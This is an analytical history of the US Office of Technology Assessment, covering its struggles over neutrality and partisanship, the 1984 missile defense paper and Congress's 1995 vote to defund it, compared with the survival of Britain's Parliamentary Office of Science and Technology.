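OTA's reviewers judged each report as a document on its own and chose not to measure whether it had affected legislation. They did count requests for assessments, which came from 19 House committees and 16 Senate committees between 1985 and the review. That is a wide spread for an office that critics accused of serving a narrow group, but requests had to go through chairs, so the count measures demand among chairs, not among other members. The reviewers also interviewed 17 current and former congressional staff who knew OTA's work, most of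 whom praised it. They interviewed no members of Congress and no one who had ignored the office.

In about 2006, Cope reported that over half of the more than 1,000 parliamentarians had signed up for everything POST published, though Palmer's wastebasket shows that signing up doesn't mean reading it. From January to July 2025, according to Bennett, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings cited POST's research, as did 112 publications outside Parliament. The website received over 190,000 views in the first six months of the year, but this figure does not separate members from other visitors, such as students and journalists.

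Bennett argues that the citation count is too low, because one debate may contain several citations, members do not always name their source, and private meetings leave no record. That is true, but a citation can also exaggerate influence. Committees mostly use POST's facts to support their conclusions, and the count cannot be used to tell whether the facts led to a conclusion or were added afterward. The count also misses cases where a briefing persuaded a member to drop a bad amendment or a committee to skip a pointless inquiry.

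The counts also leave out people who have never heard of the office. In the 2000 debate, Peter Lilley, a senior Conservative, admitted to "knowing little about the existence of POST", which had then been open for 11 years. He asked why it had not examined whether global warming was happening. Richard Allan, who had proposed the motion, replied with a list of its reports on the subject going back to 1990.

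The strongest evidence that an office's advice is used comes from individual cases in which someone can trace its text into a later document. Allan described one in the same debate. The committee on Northern Ireland had asked for evidence on whether global warming might make severe storms more frequent there, and received a highly technical paper from the Meteorological Office. POST wrote a plain summary at the committee's request, and its wording became the basis of a paragraph in the committee's report.

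## How an office comes to be seen as fair

People in Parliament judge research largely by its source, so an advice office needs a good reputation among politicians who disagree with one another. OTA lacked one at first. The New Atlantis recounts that in 1973, before OTA opened, the conservative magazine *National Review* worried that Senator Edward Kennedy would turn it into a "political weapon". By 1991, a joint study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*.

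### One master or many

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, explains such changes by whom the experts answer to. Bimber thought that whether politics corrupts expertise depended on the institution. Scholars had mostly studied experts in the executive branch, and many expected corruption wherever politics and expertise met.

He begins by arguing that an advice office survives only while politicians find it useful, because it has no votes or income of its own. Suppose an adviser works for a minister who has promised farmers that they may spray pesticide from drones. If she reports that the spray drifts badly, he may thank her the first time. After a few more unwelcome reports, he will probably consult someone else, and when her post falls vacant he will prefer an expert who shares his optimism. Because nobody else's support would make up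 for losing his, her advice may shift toward his views. She doesn't have to lie for this to happen, since she can choose to study questions whose answers he will like.

Now suppose she works for a legislature, in an office that both parties oversee. A report that helps the bill's supporters will please them, but the bill's opponents sit on the same board, vote on the same budget, and may hold the majority after the next election. The safest course is to give both sides the same facts and options and keep her own preference to herself. Bimber calls this the strategy of neutrality. The staff still have opinions, but voicing them would hurt the office more than it helped.

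If Bimber is right, an office's behavior should change when those who control it change, even if its staff are no more virtuous than before. He tested the idea by tracing OTA's history and comparing the office with Congress's three other support agencies. OTA is a useful case because control of the office changed a great deal while the law and the evenly divided board stayed the same.

### The Kennedy affair

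In OTA's first years, the board ran the office much like a joint committee of Congress, and several members placed their own aides on its staff. Colin Norman reported in *Technology Review* in 1977 that most of the board's senators had done so. Other OTA officials complained that this was at odds with a nonpartisan office. Even if the parties share the board evenly, an aide who owes a job to one senator is loyal to that senator. Bimber thought the practice hurt OTA's reputation with conservatives and also with liberals who had no seat on the board.

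Kennedy, whose support had secured OTA's first funding, chaired the board at the start and again from 1977. That May, Daddario announced he would resign as director. Within days the *New York Times* columnist William Safire, a former Nixon speechwriter, claimed that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to install an aide, Ellis Mottur. According to Norman, Safire's source was Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the board's vice chair. Holt then resigned from the board, saying Kennedy and his allies dominated it. Senator Richard Schweiker, another Republican, left a week later, though he said he lacked the time. In July congressional negotiators gave OTA just over $7 million for the next year, about $1.6 million less than it had requested, and told it to cut staff.

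Holt had recently lost three arguments with Kennedy. Kennedy opposed reappointing a Texas Instruments executive to OTA's advisory council, wanted the council to review the office's work, and wanted a quick study of the data behind a proposed ban on the sweetener saccharin. Holt thought Kennedy would use the study to support a position he already held.

Some of the charges were unfair. Daddario had long said he would leave once the office was running, and he repeated this in his resignation letter, quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*. Decades later he did not recall Kennedy interfering. But Kennedy usually got his way. When the board divided on major questions, Holt and the other two House Republicans lost, and so did Olin Teague, a Democrat who had chaired the board before Kennedy's return. Teague's votes are good evidence that the quarrel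 went beyond party rivalry. Mottur withdrew as a candidate for director and later left OTA.

### Who hires the staff

Russell Peterson made the most important change in OTA's recovery, although accounts usually credit his successor, John Gibbons, who became director in 1979. Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, stopped board members from placing aides on the staff. The heads of the national academies had told him to refuse the job unless he could hire and fire. He recalled that only two members objected, one powerful senator from each party, and that one threatened to halve OTA's budget. Peterson said he replied that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". If he remembered correctly, both parties had benefited from the placements.

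Peterson then got into trouble over the agenda. His staff asked some 4,500 people and organizations for suggestions and drew up a list of major issues for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study. Kennedy called the list "the most important work OTA has done to date", according to OTA's *OTA Develops Priority List to Guide Assessment Activity* (1978). Members of Congress complained that Peterson neglected committees' immediate needs, and Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception. Peterson's deputy later said that Peterson was too committed an environmentalist to run such an office. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

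Insiders saw Gibbons, a physicist, as the office's last chance, according to Kunkle. He kept the control over hiring that Peterson had held, but went back to answering committees' questions and surveyed the committees each year about what they needed. The board also stopped choosing advisory panels, as the Federation of American Scientists describes, so the staff decided who would help answer the questions that politicians chose for OTA.

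OTA's panels brought opponents together. The panel for a 1993 study of the cost of developing drugs included drug company officials, activists and economists. The report sided with neither the industry nor its critics, but it found that the government's health laboratories had no way to protect the public's investment in new drugs.

An office can decline to recommend a policy and still reach firm conclusions about facts. In 1983 a committee asked OTA about polygraphs. The staff reviewed the existing research and found no scientific basis for using them to screen employees, though the machines did better than chance in criminal investigations. OTA's findings strongly favored one side of the debate but left the decision to Congress, which sharply restricted employers' use of polygraphs in 1988.

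Representative George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, found this approach too timid. He said in 1984 that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" more than a list of options. Four years later he still wanted OTA to be able to recommend the best one, according to *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, an Associated Press report (Reppert, 1988). Committees that have waited two years for a study might reasonably want to know what its authors would do, but a recommendation would also have given the losing side a reason to seek cuts to OTA's budget.

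### The missile defense paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defense that could eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles. The government called it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about it, so the office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who had once worked there and later became secretary of defense, to write a background paper.

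Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. A missile like the American MX burns for about three minutes and climbs to 200 kilometers in that time. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size, carrying a quarter less payload, could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers. The defense would then have less than a third of the time to find and hit each missile, and some beams cannot reach that far into the atmosphere. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He discussed more modest defenses separately, since some experts thought they would have strategic value.

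The paper skipped most of the steps that had made OTA's reports trustworthy. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how this happened. Background papers did not need the board's approval. This one cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board, and it had no advisory panel. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked for the paper in time for a hearing in April 1984. Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing and appeared to agree with them, and many commentators took the paper for OTA's official verdict.

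On June 4 the Pentagon asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; William Perry, a former under secretary of defense; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

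Warner objected that the reviewers were all unsympathetic to missile defense, and Townes had publicly opposed the program. Another reason for doubt is that Carter thanked Kent in his acknowledgments, so at least one reviewer had some connection to the paper. But the reviewers also included a general and a former Pentagon official, who were unlikely to be hostile to American weapons.

Warner also accused OTA of revealing secrets. An Army official had warned Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed the work at OTA, that the draft contained sensitive material from other offices. They published it without a formal security clearance. Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Carter had written that the subject rested on well-known physics and that he could cover it fully without classified details. Kunkle reports that the charges did not hold up.

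Warner made a stronger case about procedure. He accepted that OTA's checks as a whole were as careful as those of its sister agencies, but he pointed out that background papers skipped some of them. He wanted the board to approve everything OTA published, and OTA to print comments from the agencies whose information it used, as GAO did. These rules would have fixed a real weakness. But he also wanted board members to nominate some of the panelists and reviewers, which would have restored some of the influence over OTA's work that politicians had lost under Peterson and Gibbons.

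The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put its fuller reports on missile defense through its usual process, but they did not win over supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Warner counted about four critics of SDI for every sympathizer on the new advisory panel, and OTA's list of the panel's members includes Carter. Daniel Graham, a retired general who championed missile defense, resigned from an OTA advisory committee and accused Gibbons of leaking to the press. The 1985 report was more balanced than Carter's paper but still gave supporters little hope. In 1988 a third report found that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to help scale the program back.

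Sharfman said in 1988 that the main findings of Carter's paper had become conventional wisdom, which even the Pentagon's missile defense office would accept. He had a stake in the paper, but OTA's longer studies reached similar conclusions. Shuger's *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* suggested that OTA might already have defeated SDI. The Federation of American Scientists believes OTA passed a test of its independence by refusing to withdraw the paper. But Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican and the board's vice chair, said the office had "wasted a lot of time" as a rallying point for dissidents. In March 1984, a month before the paper appeared, he had warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

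If Gibbons had cared only about caution, he would have withdrawn the paper, since it angered a popular president and leading Republican senators. Bimber's theory can still explain why he could refuse. A Republican senator had helped request the paper, Democrats controlled the House, and a board drawn equally from both parties, not any one politician, had appointed Gibbons to his six-year term. Nixon's science advisers had no such protection when they disagreed with him about antiballistic missiles and the supersonic airliner.

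### Why Republicans saw bias

Some conservatives distrusted OTA even apart from the missile dispute. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro called OTA's studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". He thought they often favored subjects that Kennedy and other liberals cared about. The history website Bunk contrasts this criticism with a 1977 GAO review that credited OTA with "significant contributions in areas of concern to Congress". Neither judgment is much evidence about the office under Gibbons, who had been director for only about a year when Lambro's book came out.

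Adam Keiper's history in The New Atlantis gives a fuller account of the Republican case. A Democrat conceived OTA and became its first director, and Kennedy was involved from its founding to its closure. Gibbons was close to Al Gore, and when he joined the Clinton White House in 1993, he took several senior staff members with him. A few former employees told Keiper that 80 to 90 percent of their colleagues had been Democrats. Keiper also mentions that Peterson joined the Democratic Party in 1996 and that most people calling for OTA's return were liberals. These two facts may explain why Republicans later opposed reviving the office, but they came too late to affect its closure.

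The staff's politics matter only if they make the reports unfair, and the best evidence on that comes from people who wrote them. One former staff member told Keiper that analysts who disliked a proposal would collect "all the valid technical reasons" against it and overlook reasons why it might work. This kind of bias is difficult to catch because a reviewer who checked such a report line by line would find no errors. For example, an analyst who dislikes drone spraying could list every way that wind carries pesticide and never look for farms where drones had reduced this drift.

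An advisory panel can catch such gaps if some of its members want the idea to succeed, which is why the makeup of the missile defense panel mattered so much. The evidence of bias is limited. It rests on a few recollections, and nobody seems to have compared a large sample of OTA's reports with what its critics thought they had left out. Democrats sometimes complained too, notably about reports on deregulation. But complaints from both sides do not prove that an office is balanced, because it can annoy one party far more often than the other.

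### Whose values, and whose voices

Critics on the other side thought OTA looked too neutral. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Richard Sclove argued that OTA encouraged the belief that policy analysis can be objective and so hid the value judgments behind every study. For example, an analyst who weighs pesticide drift against labor costs has already chosen which effects to count. A neighbor may mind most that nobody asked her before exposing her to the spray, and better drift measurements will not address that complaint.

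In his report *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) proposed combining expert analysis with citizen participation. One of his models was the Danish consensus conference, in which a group of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. The Congressional Research Service also records complaints that OTA had too few ways to hear from the public and covered ethical and social questions inconsistently.

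Congress created OTA's advisory council partly to give the public a voice after dropping public members from the board, according to a Congressional Research Service study of the law's history. But the council's members were rarely ordinary citizens. When OTA closed, they included several professors, a venture capitalist, a coal company executive and a retired president of Dow Chemical.

OTA's staff replied that they had listened to the public, and that the thousands of people who joined panels and workshops had helped them see how lay and technically trained people viewed an issue differently. Some reports support this. A study of offshore oil in the 1970s drew on considerable public input, and a report on Alzheimer's disease described a month in the life of a family looking for help. Still, most panel members were there because they had expertise or represented an organized interest, and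 an organized group such as a beekeepers' association does not represent everyone who lives beside a sprayed field.

OTA's study of unorthodox cancer treatments shows the limits of its approach. Supporters of the treatments objected that the official in charge had worked at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading center of conventional cancer care, and in 1990 protesters came to OTA's offices. Gibbons said that on this subject "people don't understand the science but are passionately concerned about it". He may have been right about the science, but the protesters were also questioning who should judge the treatments, which more data would not have settled.

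Sclove and the Republican critics agreed that OTA's neutral tone could hide value judgments, though they wanted different remedies. Bimber's theory is compatible with this criticism, because by neutrality he means not taking sides between the parties. Staff can avoid endorsing any bill and still share assumptions that neither they nor Congress notice. Citizens' panels might expose some of those assumptions, but a panel that reached a verdict on a pending bill would help one party and give the other reason to blame the office.

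### Few enemies and few defenders

Kunkle thought that OTA had to avoid controversy to be seen as unbiased, but that an office that avoids controversy "risks becoming invisible", as Lewis Branscomb, a member of OTA's advisory council, put it. Kunkle also thought that OTA had largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984, though the 1988 missile defense report and the cancer study do not fit that description well.

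Will Rinehart argues in Cato Unbound that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency to defend it when Congress cut its own budget in 1995. He suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely, because the Democrats, the party most likely to support it, lost both chambers in the 1994 election. An openly Democratic OTA would have been an even easier target, and Rinehart warns that any revival would need support from both parties.

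Others doubt that Republicans ever accepted OTA as neutral. Washington Monthly attributes its closure to "a political grudge". Keiper believes that many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal to keep funding but rarely said so in public, which makes the claim hard to check. He also notes that most ordinary members felt no connection to the office because it worked mainly with committee chairs, and that the many newcomers elected in 1994 barely knew it existed.

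The best test of whether neutrality itself was to blame is to compare OTA with Congress's three other support agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, CRS and GAO also served both parties, and Congress kept all of them in 1995. In Bimber's view, the difference was that OTA's contribution to lawmaking was less formal and routine than theirs. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and CRS answered half a million questions from Congress a year, many from members who could never have ordered an OTA study.

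## How Congress closed its technology office in 1995

In November 1994, Republicans won majorities in both chambers of Congress for the first time since OTA was created. They had promised to shrink the government and planned to start with Congress's own budget. OTA closed less than eleven months later, although its supporters had won two of the three House votes on its funding.

### Losing the money and keeping the law

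Repealing OTA's founding law would have required both chambers to pass a bill, but cutting off its funding was easier. OTA's yearly appropriation came in an act that also funded the House, the Senate, the Library of Congress and the other support agencies. If that act included no money for OTA, the office could not pay its staff after the fiscal year ended on September 30.

OTA needed both chambers to agree on its funding every year, so either chamber could close it by holding out for none. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a spending bill, a conference committee drawn from both writes the final text, and each chamber then accepts or rejects it whole. A member who wanted to rescue OTA at that stage had to vote against the entire legislative budget. The president can also veto only a whole bill. In *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995),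 the American Institute of Physics expected President Clinton not to fight Congress over its own operations.

For two decades Congress had used this yearly power mostly to increase OTA's budget. The Congressional Research Service puts the first appropriation, for fiscal year 1974, at $2 million, or $8.6 million in 2019 prices. By fiscal 1995 OTA received $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. Members in the 1995 debate spoke of $22 million, probably because Congress had first granted that amount and then taken back $0.7 million. In 2019 prices, OTA's budget peaked at $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, before the Republicans took over.

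Congress also limited OTA's staff. The office had 42 people in fiscal 1974 and 151 in fiscal 1977, the year of the quarrel over Senator Kennedy's influence. Congress then imposed a cap of 130 employees, which it raised to 139 for fiscal 1984 and 143 for fiscal 1985. OTA reported 143 employees every year from 1985 to 1991, and the cap stayed at that level until the office closed.

### Three votes in the House

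Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the legislative budget for fiscal 1996. His bill reached the House in June 1995 with no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat who had previously chaired the subcommittee, proposed restoring $18.62 million, about 15 percent less than OTA had been getting. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, offered a cheaper substitute that would cut OTA's budget to $15 million, move the office into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and take the money from the rest of the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. Representative Henry Hyde said this would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs while preserving its function.

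On June 21 the House voted 228 to 201 to replace the wording of Fazio's amendment with Houghton's, according to the Congressional Record (1995). It then voted 214 to 213 against adding the amendment to the bill.

Twenty-three members, 21 of them Republicans, voted for Houghton's wording and then against adding it to the bill. Some may have wanted to close OTA but preferred a budget of $15 million to one of $18.62 million if it stayed open. Others may have given in to their leaders between the two votes.

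David Bonior, a senior Democrat, protested that the chairman had announced the result while two Democrats stood at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out. Earl Hilliard of Alabama and Thomas Foglietta of Pennsylvania had both supported Houghton's wording on the previous vote, and with their votes the amendment would have passed 215 to 214. The chairman denied Bonior's charge. Democrats were already angry because the Science Committee had held its own vote while the House was voting, so some members had to rush between the two. They forced recorded votes on motions to end the day's business, and the House adjourned with the bill unfinished.

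The next day Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the count but said that many Republicans who had backed Houghton felt "their victory had been snatched from them". According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), House leaders then agreed to cancel the disputed vote and hold it again. Packard warned members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment, but the House passed it by 220 to 204 (Congressional Record, June 22). Seven of the 23 members who had switched sides switched back, which suggests that annoyance at how the leaders had won influenced some votes.

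The House passed this amendment, although the Congressional Research Service wrote in a 2020 report that it never did. The same report quotes a Senate committee objecting that the House had adopted it. Congress later dropped the plan.

### The Senate and the conference

The House vote surprised Roger Herdman, the physician who had succeeded Gibbons as OTA's director. *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* (Sternberg, 1995) reported his warning that the Senate could still undo the vote. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who wanted to close the office, chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled its funding. He was also secretary of the Senate Republican Conference, the party's caucus, which had formally endorsed closing the office.

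The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the bill ended OTA. On July 20, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed giving it $15 million while the Librarian of Congress worked out how to merge it with GAO and the Government Printing Office. The Librarian would have had 120 days to report, according to the text in the Congressional Record, and the merged office was to open by 2002.

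Kennedy, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens supported Hollings's amendment, although Hatch and Stevens had both criticized OTA's work on missile defense. The Senate set the amendment aside by 54 to 45.

Conference committees often settle on an amount between the two chambers' figures, which here might have meant several million dollars for a small office. But most of the negotiators would come from the subcommittees that Packard and Mack led. After losing in the House, Packard had said, "I'm going to fight to shut it down in conference." He would be negotiating for the House while wanting to reverse its decision. AIP checked the likely Republican negotiators' votes and found that all but one seemed to oppose keeping OTA.

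House and Senate negotiators dropped OTA's funding on July 27 (Sternberg, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, 1995). Some Democrats agreed, including Harry Reid of Nevada, and the conference accepted his view that OTA was "a luxury" (COSSA, *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office*, 1995).

Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close in an orderly way. Leary (1995) reported in the *New York Times* article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that most of the 130 professional staff were still at work a week before the closure. They expected to finish 60 to 65 reports that year, instead of the usual 50 or so, though they had to shorten some and abandon others. One abandoned study was about how to keep weapons of mass destruction from harming people if terrorists obtained them. OTA closed on September 29.

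### What the closure saved

Packard presented his bill as an example to the rest of the government. He said that if every part of the federal budget shrank in the same proportion, the deficit would fall by $133 billion in a year. Besides OTA, the bill cut members' free historical calendars, the subsidized office that handled flags flown over the Capitol, the House barber shop's revolving fund, and 2,350 legislative branch jobs.

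OTA's $22 million was about a seventh of the $155 million that Packard wanted to save. He said the whole bill made up only 0.12 percent of the federal budget, which puts OTA's share at about 0.0015 percent. His subcommittee was $26 million below its spending limit, more than enough to keep OTA at its old size.

Houghton's amendment would have slightly reduced total spending, since it gave CRS $15 million and took $16.6 million from elsewhere in the Library. Packard objected that the Library would lose 306 jobs and a quarter of its cataloging. This was a reasonable worry, though Fazio thought the unused $26 million could repair the damage in conference. But Packard also called the vote a test of "a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies". He wanted to be able to say that Congress had eliminated an agency, which he could not have done if a smaller OTA had survived inside CRS.

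This is good evidence that the closure was largely symbolic. It also fits *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019), which attributes the closure to a conservative wave led by Gingrich. It fits less well with Gibbons's explanation that some members had an "anti-intellectual and anti-science mentality". Republicans were glad to buy technology but did not think they needed an office to assess it. Gingrich liked to talk of a "cyber" Congress, and Packard's bill paid for new office computers and gave the Library more money to digitize its collections.

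### Duplication, lateness and old grudges

Packard said he chose to close OTA because its work duplicated that of other agencies. CRS had a science division and GAO had some scientific staff, he said, and they "can do the same thing as OTA". The argument dated from at least 1979, when Senator Sasser repeated it at a hearing. In the Senate debate, according to the Congressional Record, one opponent of OTA cited its report on estimates of national health spending, which he thought had little to do with technology. Estimating the cost of health reform does sound more like work for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). But OTA had published nearly 750 reports and papers, and Packard, who praised its "invaluable service", did not name any that repeated another agency's study.

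The Senate Appropriations Committee agreed that OTA should close, but it rejected his reasoning, shared by the House committee, that CRS could do OTA's work. It said that OTA and CRS differed greatly in their purposes, methods and governance, and that merging them would "substantially harm" CRS, so it did not want to give CRS the work.

Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, told the Senate that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' questions. Both had tight budgets. Supporters of the closure also suggested that the National Academy of Sciences could replace OTA. But CRS quotes Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who wrote in 2006 that the National Academies usually bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. Many members would rather see their options and choose for themselves. GAO published its first technology assessment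 in 2002, so even if other agencies could do OTA's work, none did for seven years.

Packard also complained that some reports arrived too late to be useful, a charge that OTA's own reviewers had largely accepted in 1993. It was not true of every study. In September 1994 Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, asked OTA how much telephone companies would have to spend so that the police could carry out legal wiretaps on new equipment. By June he had preliminary results, and he expected the final report in July. More importantly, Congress had put up with slow reports for twenty years, so lateness helps to explain why few members thought OTA indispensable but not why they closed it in 1995.

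Packard also complained that OTA had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress abandoned after spending billions of dollars. If he was right, OTA had done too little, which is a different failing from duplicating others' work.

Some members of Congress may have voted against OTA because of its past reports and a suspicion that it leaned left, without saying so publicly. Hatch and Stevens, the Republicans with the best-documented grudges against OTA, do not fit this explanation, because they sponsored the effort to save it. They may have come to value the office, or thought a flawed adviser was better than none.

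### Who would miss it

The Federation of American Scientists blames the closure on how few members of Congress used OTA. *In Memoriam*, Houghton's (1995) farewell to the office, reports that OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, which is a lot for fewer than 200 people. But only 31 members had ever served on its board, and those members had the most contact with the office.

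Oxley, for example, described himself as a relative newcomer to OTA and said he had discovered "a wealth of knowledge and insight" there after he joined the board and asked for the wiretapping study. Members who neither sat on the board nor led a committee had no easy way to discover this. OTA's supporters expressed a similar view to Leary, and Gibbons told him, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one".

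The vote on June 22 does not fit easily with the Federation's explanation. In a House with a Republican majority, 220 members defied the Speaker and voted to take money from the Library of Congress to keep OTA open. The office had support, but it lacked members willing to hold up something else to save it. Once the conference committee had dropped OTA, members could save it only by voting down the money for their own staff and offices, and Congress approved the final bill without it.

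OTA's benefits were also hard for any one member to claim. James Walsh, a New York Republican, told the House that an OTA study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration had helped save $368 million. If he was right, that amount would have covered nearly 17 years of OTA at its 1995 budget. But the savings went to the Treasury, and no member's district lost anything visible when the office closed. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* conceded that OTA's reports only occasionally had a clear and identifiable impact.

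The most plausible explanation is that Congress wanted a symbolic budget cut and support for OTA was weak. Unlike earlier Congresses, this one needed to show that it could close one of its own agencies, which would explain the timing. It probably chose OTA because the office's supporters liked it but could manage without it.

### Why the other three agencies stayed open

Packard's bill treated Congress's four support agencies differently. It cut GAO's budget by 15 percent, the first step toward a 25 percent cut over two years. The 15 percent cut was more than twice what Congress spent on OTA. CRS received an increase of $1,000, so it had to cover its staff's pay raises from its existing budget. CBO got no increase, although Congress had just given it a large new job.

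That job came from one of the new majority's first laws, which aimed to stop Congress from ordering states and local governments to do things without paying for them. CBO had to estimate whether a bill would cost those governments more than $50 million, and if it would, a member could formally object on the floor. Immediately after the House voted to save OTA on June 22, it turned to an amendment by William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, to give CBO $1.1 million more, taken from the Library's American Folklife Center. Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican, said that without the amendment the new law would "have no teeth".

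Republicans needed CBO's estimates to enforce their own law, but no law required an OTA study before a bill could proceed. This supports Bimber's view of why OTA was the agency that closed. CRS was protected by the many members who sent it questions. GAO looked for waste and fraud, which suited a party that wanted to cut spending. GAO still lost hundreds of jobs, but its usefulness gave the majority a reason to keep the rest.

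GAO's size alone may not explain why it survived. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) cites research that found budget size to have very little effect on whether an agency survives, and argues that how big people believe the agency to be matters instead. Packard counted OTA as one of "two or three or four agencies doing essentially the same work", and even an office with a small budget can add to that count.

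### How often American agencies die

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only about 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. His method misses any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it is most likely to miss short-lived agencies. This weakens the study's apparent support for the common claim that government agencies live forever.

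Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies from their creation and found that 62 percent of those created since 1946 had closed by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, gives a slightly lower figure of 59 percent (251 of 426) and lists OTA among the agencies that had closed. By either count, an office like OTA was more likely than not to close within fifty years.

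Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency closures, because an agency is more at risk when its opponents gain power. OTA's closure fits this pattern well. Republicans had controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, but the House had stayed Democratic, and OTA had survived even the missile defense dispute. In 1995 it faced two Republican chambers for the first time. Republicans had also set out to close three science agencies in the Interior Department.

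The timing of OTA's closure fits less well with *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), a statistical study of federal agencies between 1946 and 1997. In that study, the risk of closure was highest about five years after an agency's creation and lower when the deficit was high or the parties shared power. OTA survived its fifth year, 1977, although two Republicans left its board and Congress cut its budget. It closed in its twenty-third year, when the deficit was large and a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress. But divided government protects an agency only if the side that wants to keep it can block its closure. OTA worked for Congress alone, Republicans controlled both chambers, and Clinton could have saved it only by vetoing the budget that also paid for the rest of Congress's work.

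## How the UK office lasted, and how other European offices fared

When Congress closed OTA in 1995, POST, the office British MPs had modelled on it, was six years old, had a handful of staff, and had secure funding for only a few more years. POST is still open. Michael Clark, who had chaired its board, thought the difference was size. According to the UK Parliament record, he told the Commons in 2000 that OTA "got bigger and bigger" until it was too expensive to keep, while POST had "remained neat and small". Parliaments in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Flanders also had technology offices, and the Danish and Flemish ones closed. Comparing all these offices gives a better test of Clark's explanation than comparing only OTA and POST.

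### Three years, then five, then for good

POST spent its first three years as a charity funded by donations. In 1991 its chairman, Sir Ian Lloyd, asked a Commons committee to give the office public funding. MPs and peers received a questionnaire about its work. Ledgerwood found that most replies were favorable, though some members suspected that POST duplicated the research service of the House of Commons Library. The committee still recommended public funding, and both Houses agreed in 1992. In April 1993 the House of Commons Commission, which runs the House's administration, took responsibility for POST. The staff moved from rented rooms to the parliamentary estate in 1994.

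Parliament at first funded POST for limited periods. Clark recalled winning a three-year extension and then a five-year one. His account fits the dates, since the two extensions add up to the eight years between April 1993 and April 2001, when POST became permanent. The Commons Information Committee reviewed the office in 1995 and again in 2000.

Each review required POST to show a few members what it had done, and some of those members later used this evidence to argue for it. The committee's 2000 report listed POST's papers over four pages, and committee chairs wrote in with examples, such as the plain-language summary of storm research that POST had prepared for the Northern Ireland committee. Clark, who by then chaired the Science and Technology Committee, said that POST had recommended more than half of the outside advisers his committee used. Andrew Miller, a Labour MP who had sat on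 the Information Committee in two successive parliaments, told the Commons that he had studied POST carefully because the decision concerned public money, and that Parliament needed "more of it".

Long terms also helped POST survive. Between reviews, nobody in the British Parliament had to decide whether POST should exist, while OTA's opponents could try to cut off its funding every year. But temporary status had drawbacks for the staff. Richard Allan, who proposed the 2000 motion, argued that permanence would give them security and allow a better career structure.

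The Commons debated the motion for about half an hour late on a November evening and approved it without a vote, with support from both the government and the official opposition. Dominic Grieve, speaking for the Conservatives, passed on one complaint, which he thought had come from the Defence Committee, that POST sometimes overlapped with other briefing services, but he called this a detail that the board could easily settle. The lack of opposition is only modest evidence of support. Four of the seven members who spoke had chaired POST's board or reviewed its work, and by the minister's count five had science degrees. The debate shows that POST had committed supporters and no determined opponents, but it is little guide to the views of the hundreds of members who stayed away.

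Two years later the Defence Committee asked POST to investigate claims by witnesses that sabotage at civil nuclear sites could have very serious consequences. The committee felt unqualified to judge the claims itself. The work took two years and produced the longest report in POST's history, according to a 2008 article in Science in Parliament by Ashok Kumar, the board's chair, and David Cope, POST's director. The journal belongs to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, the group that founded POST.

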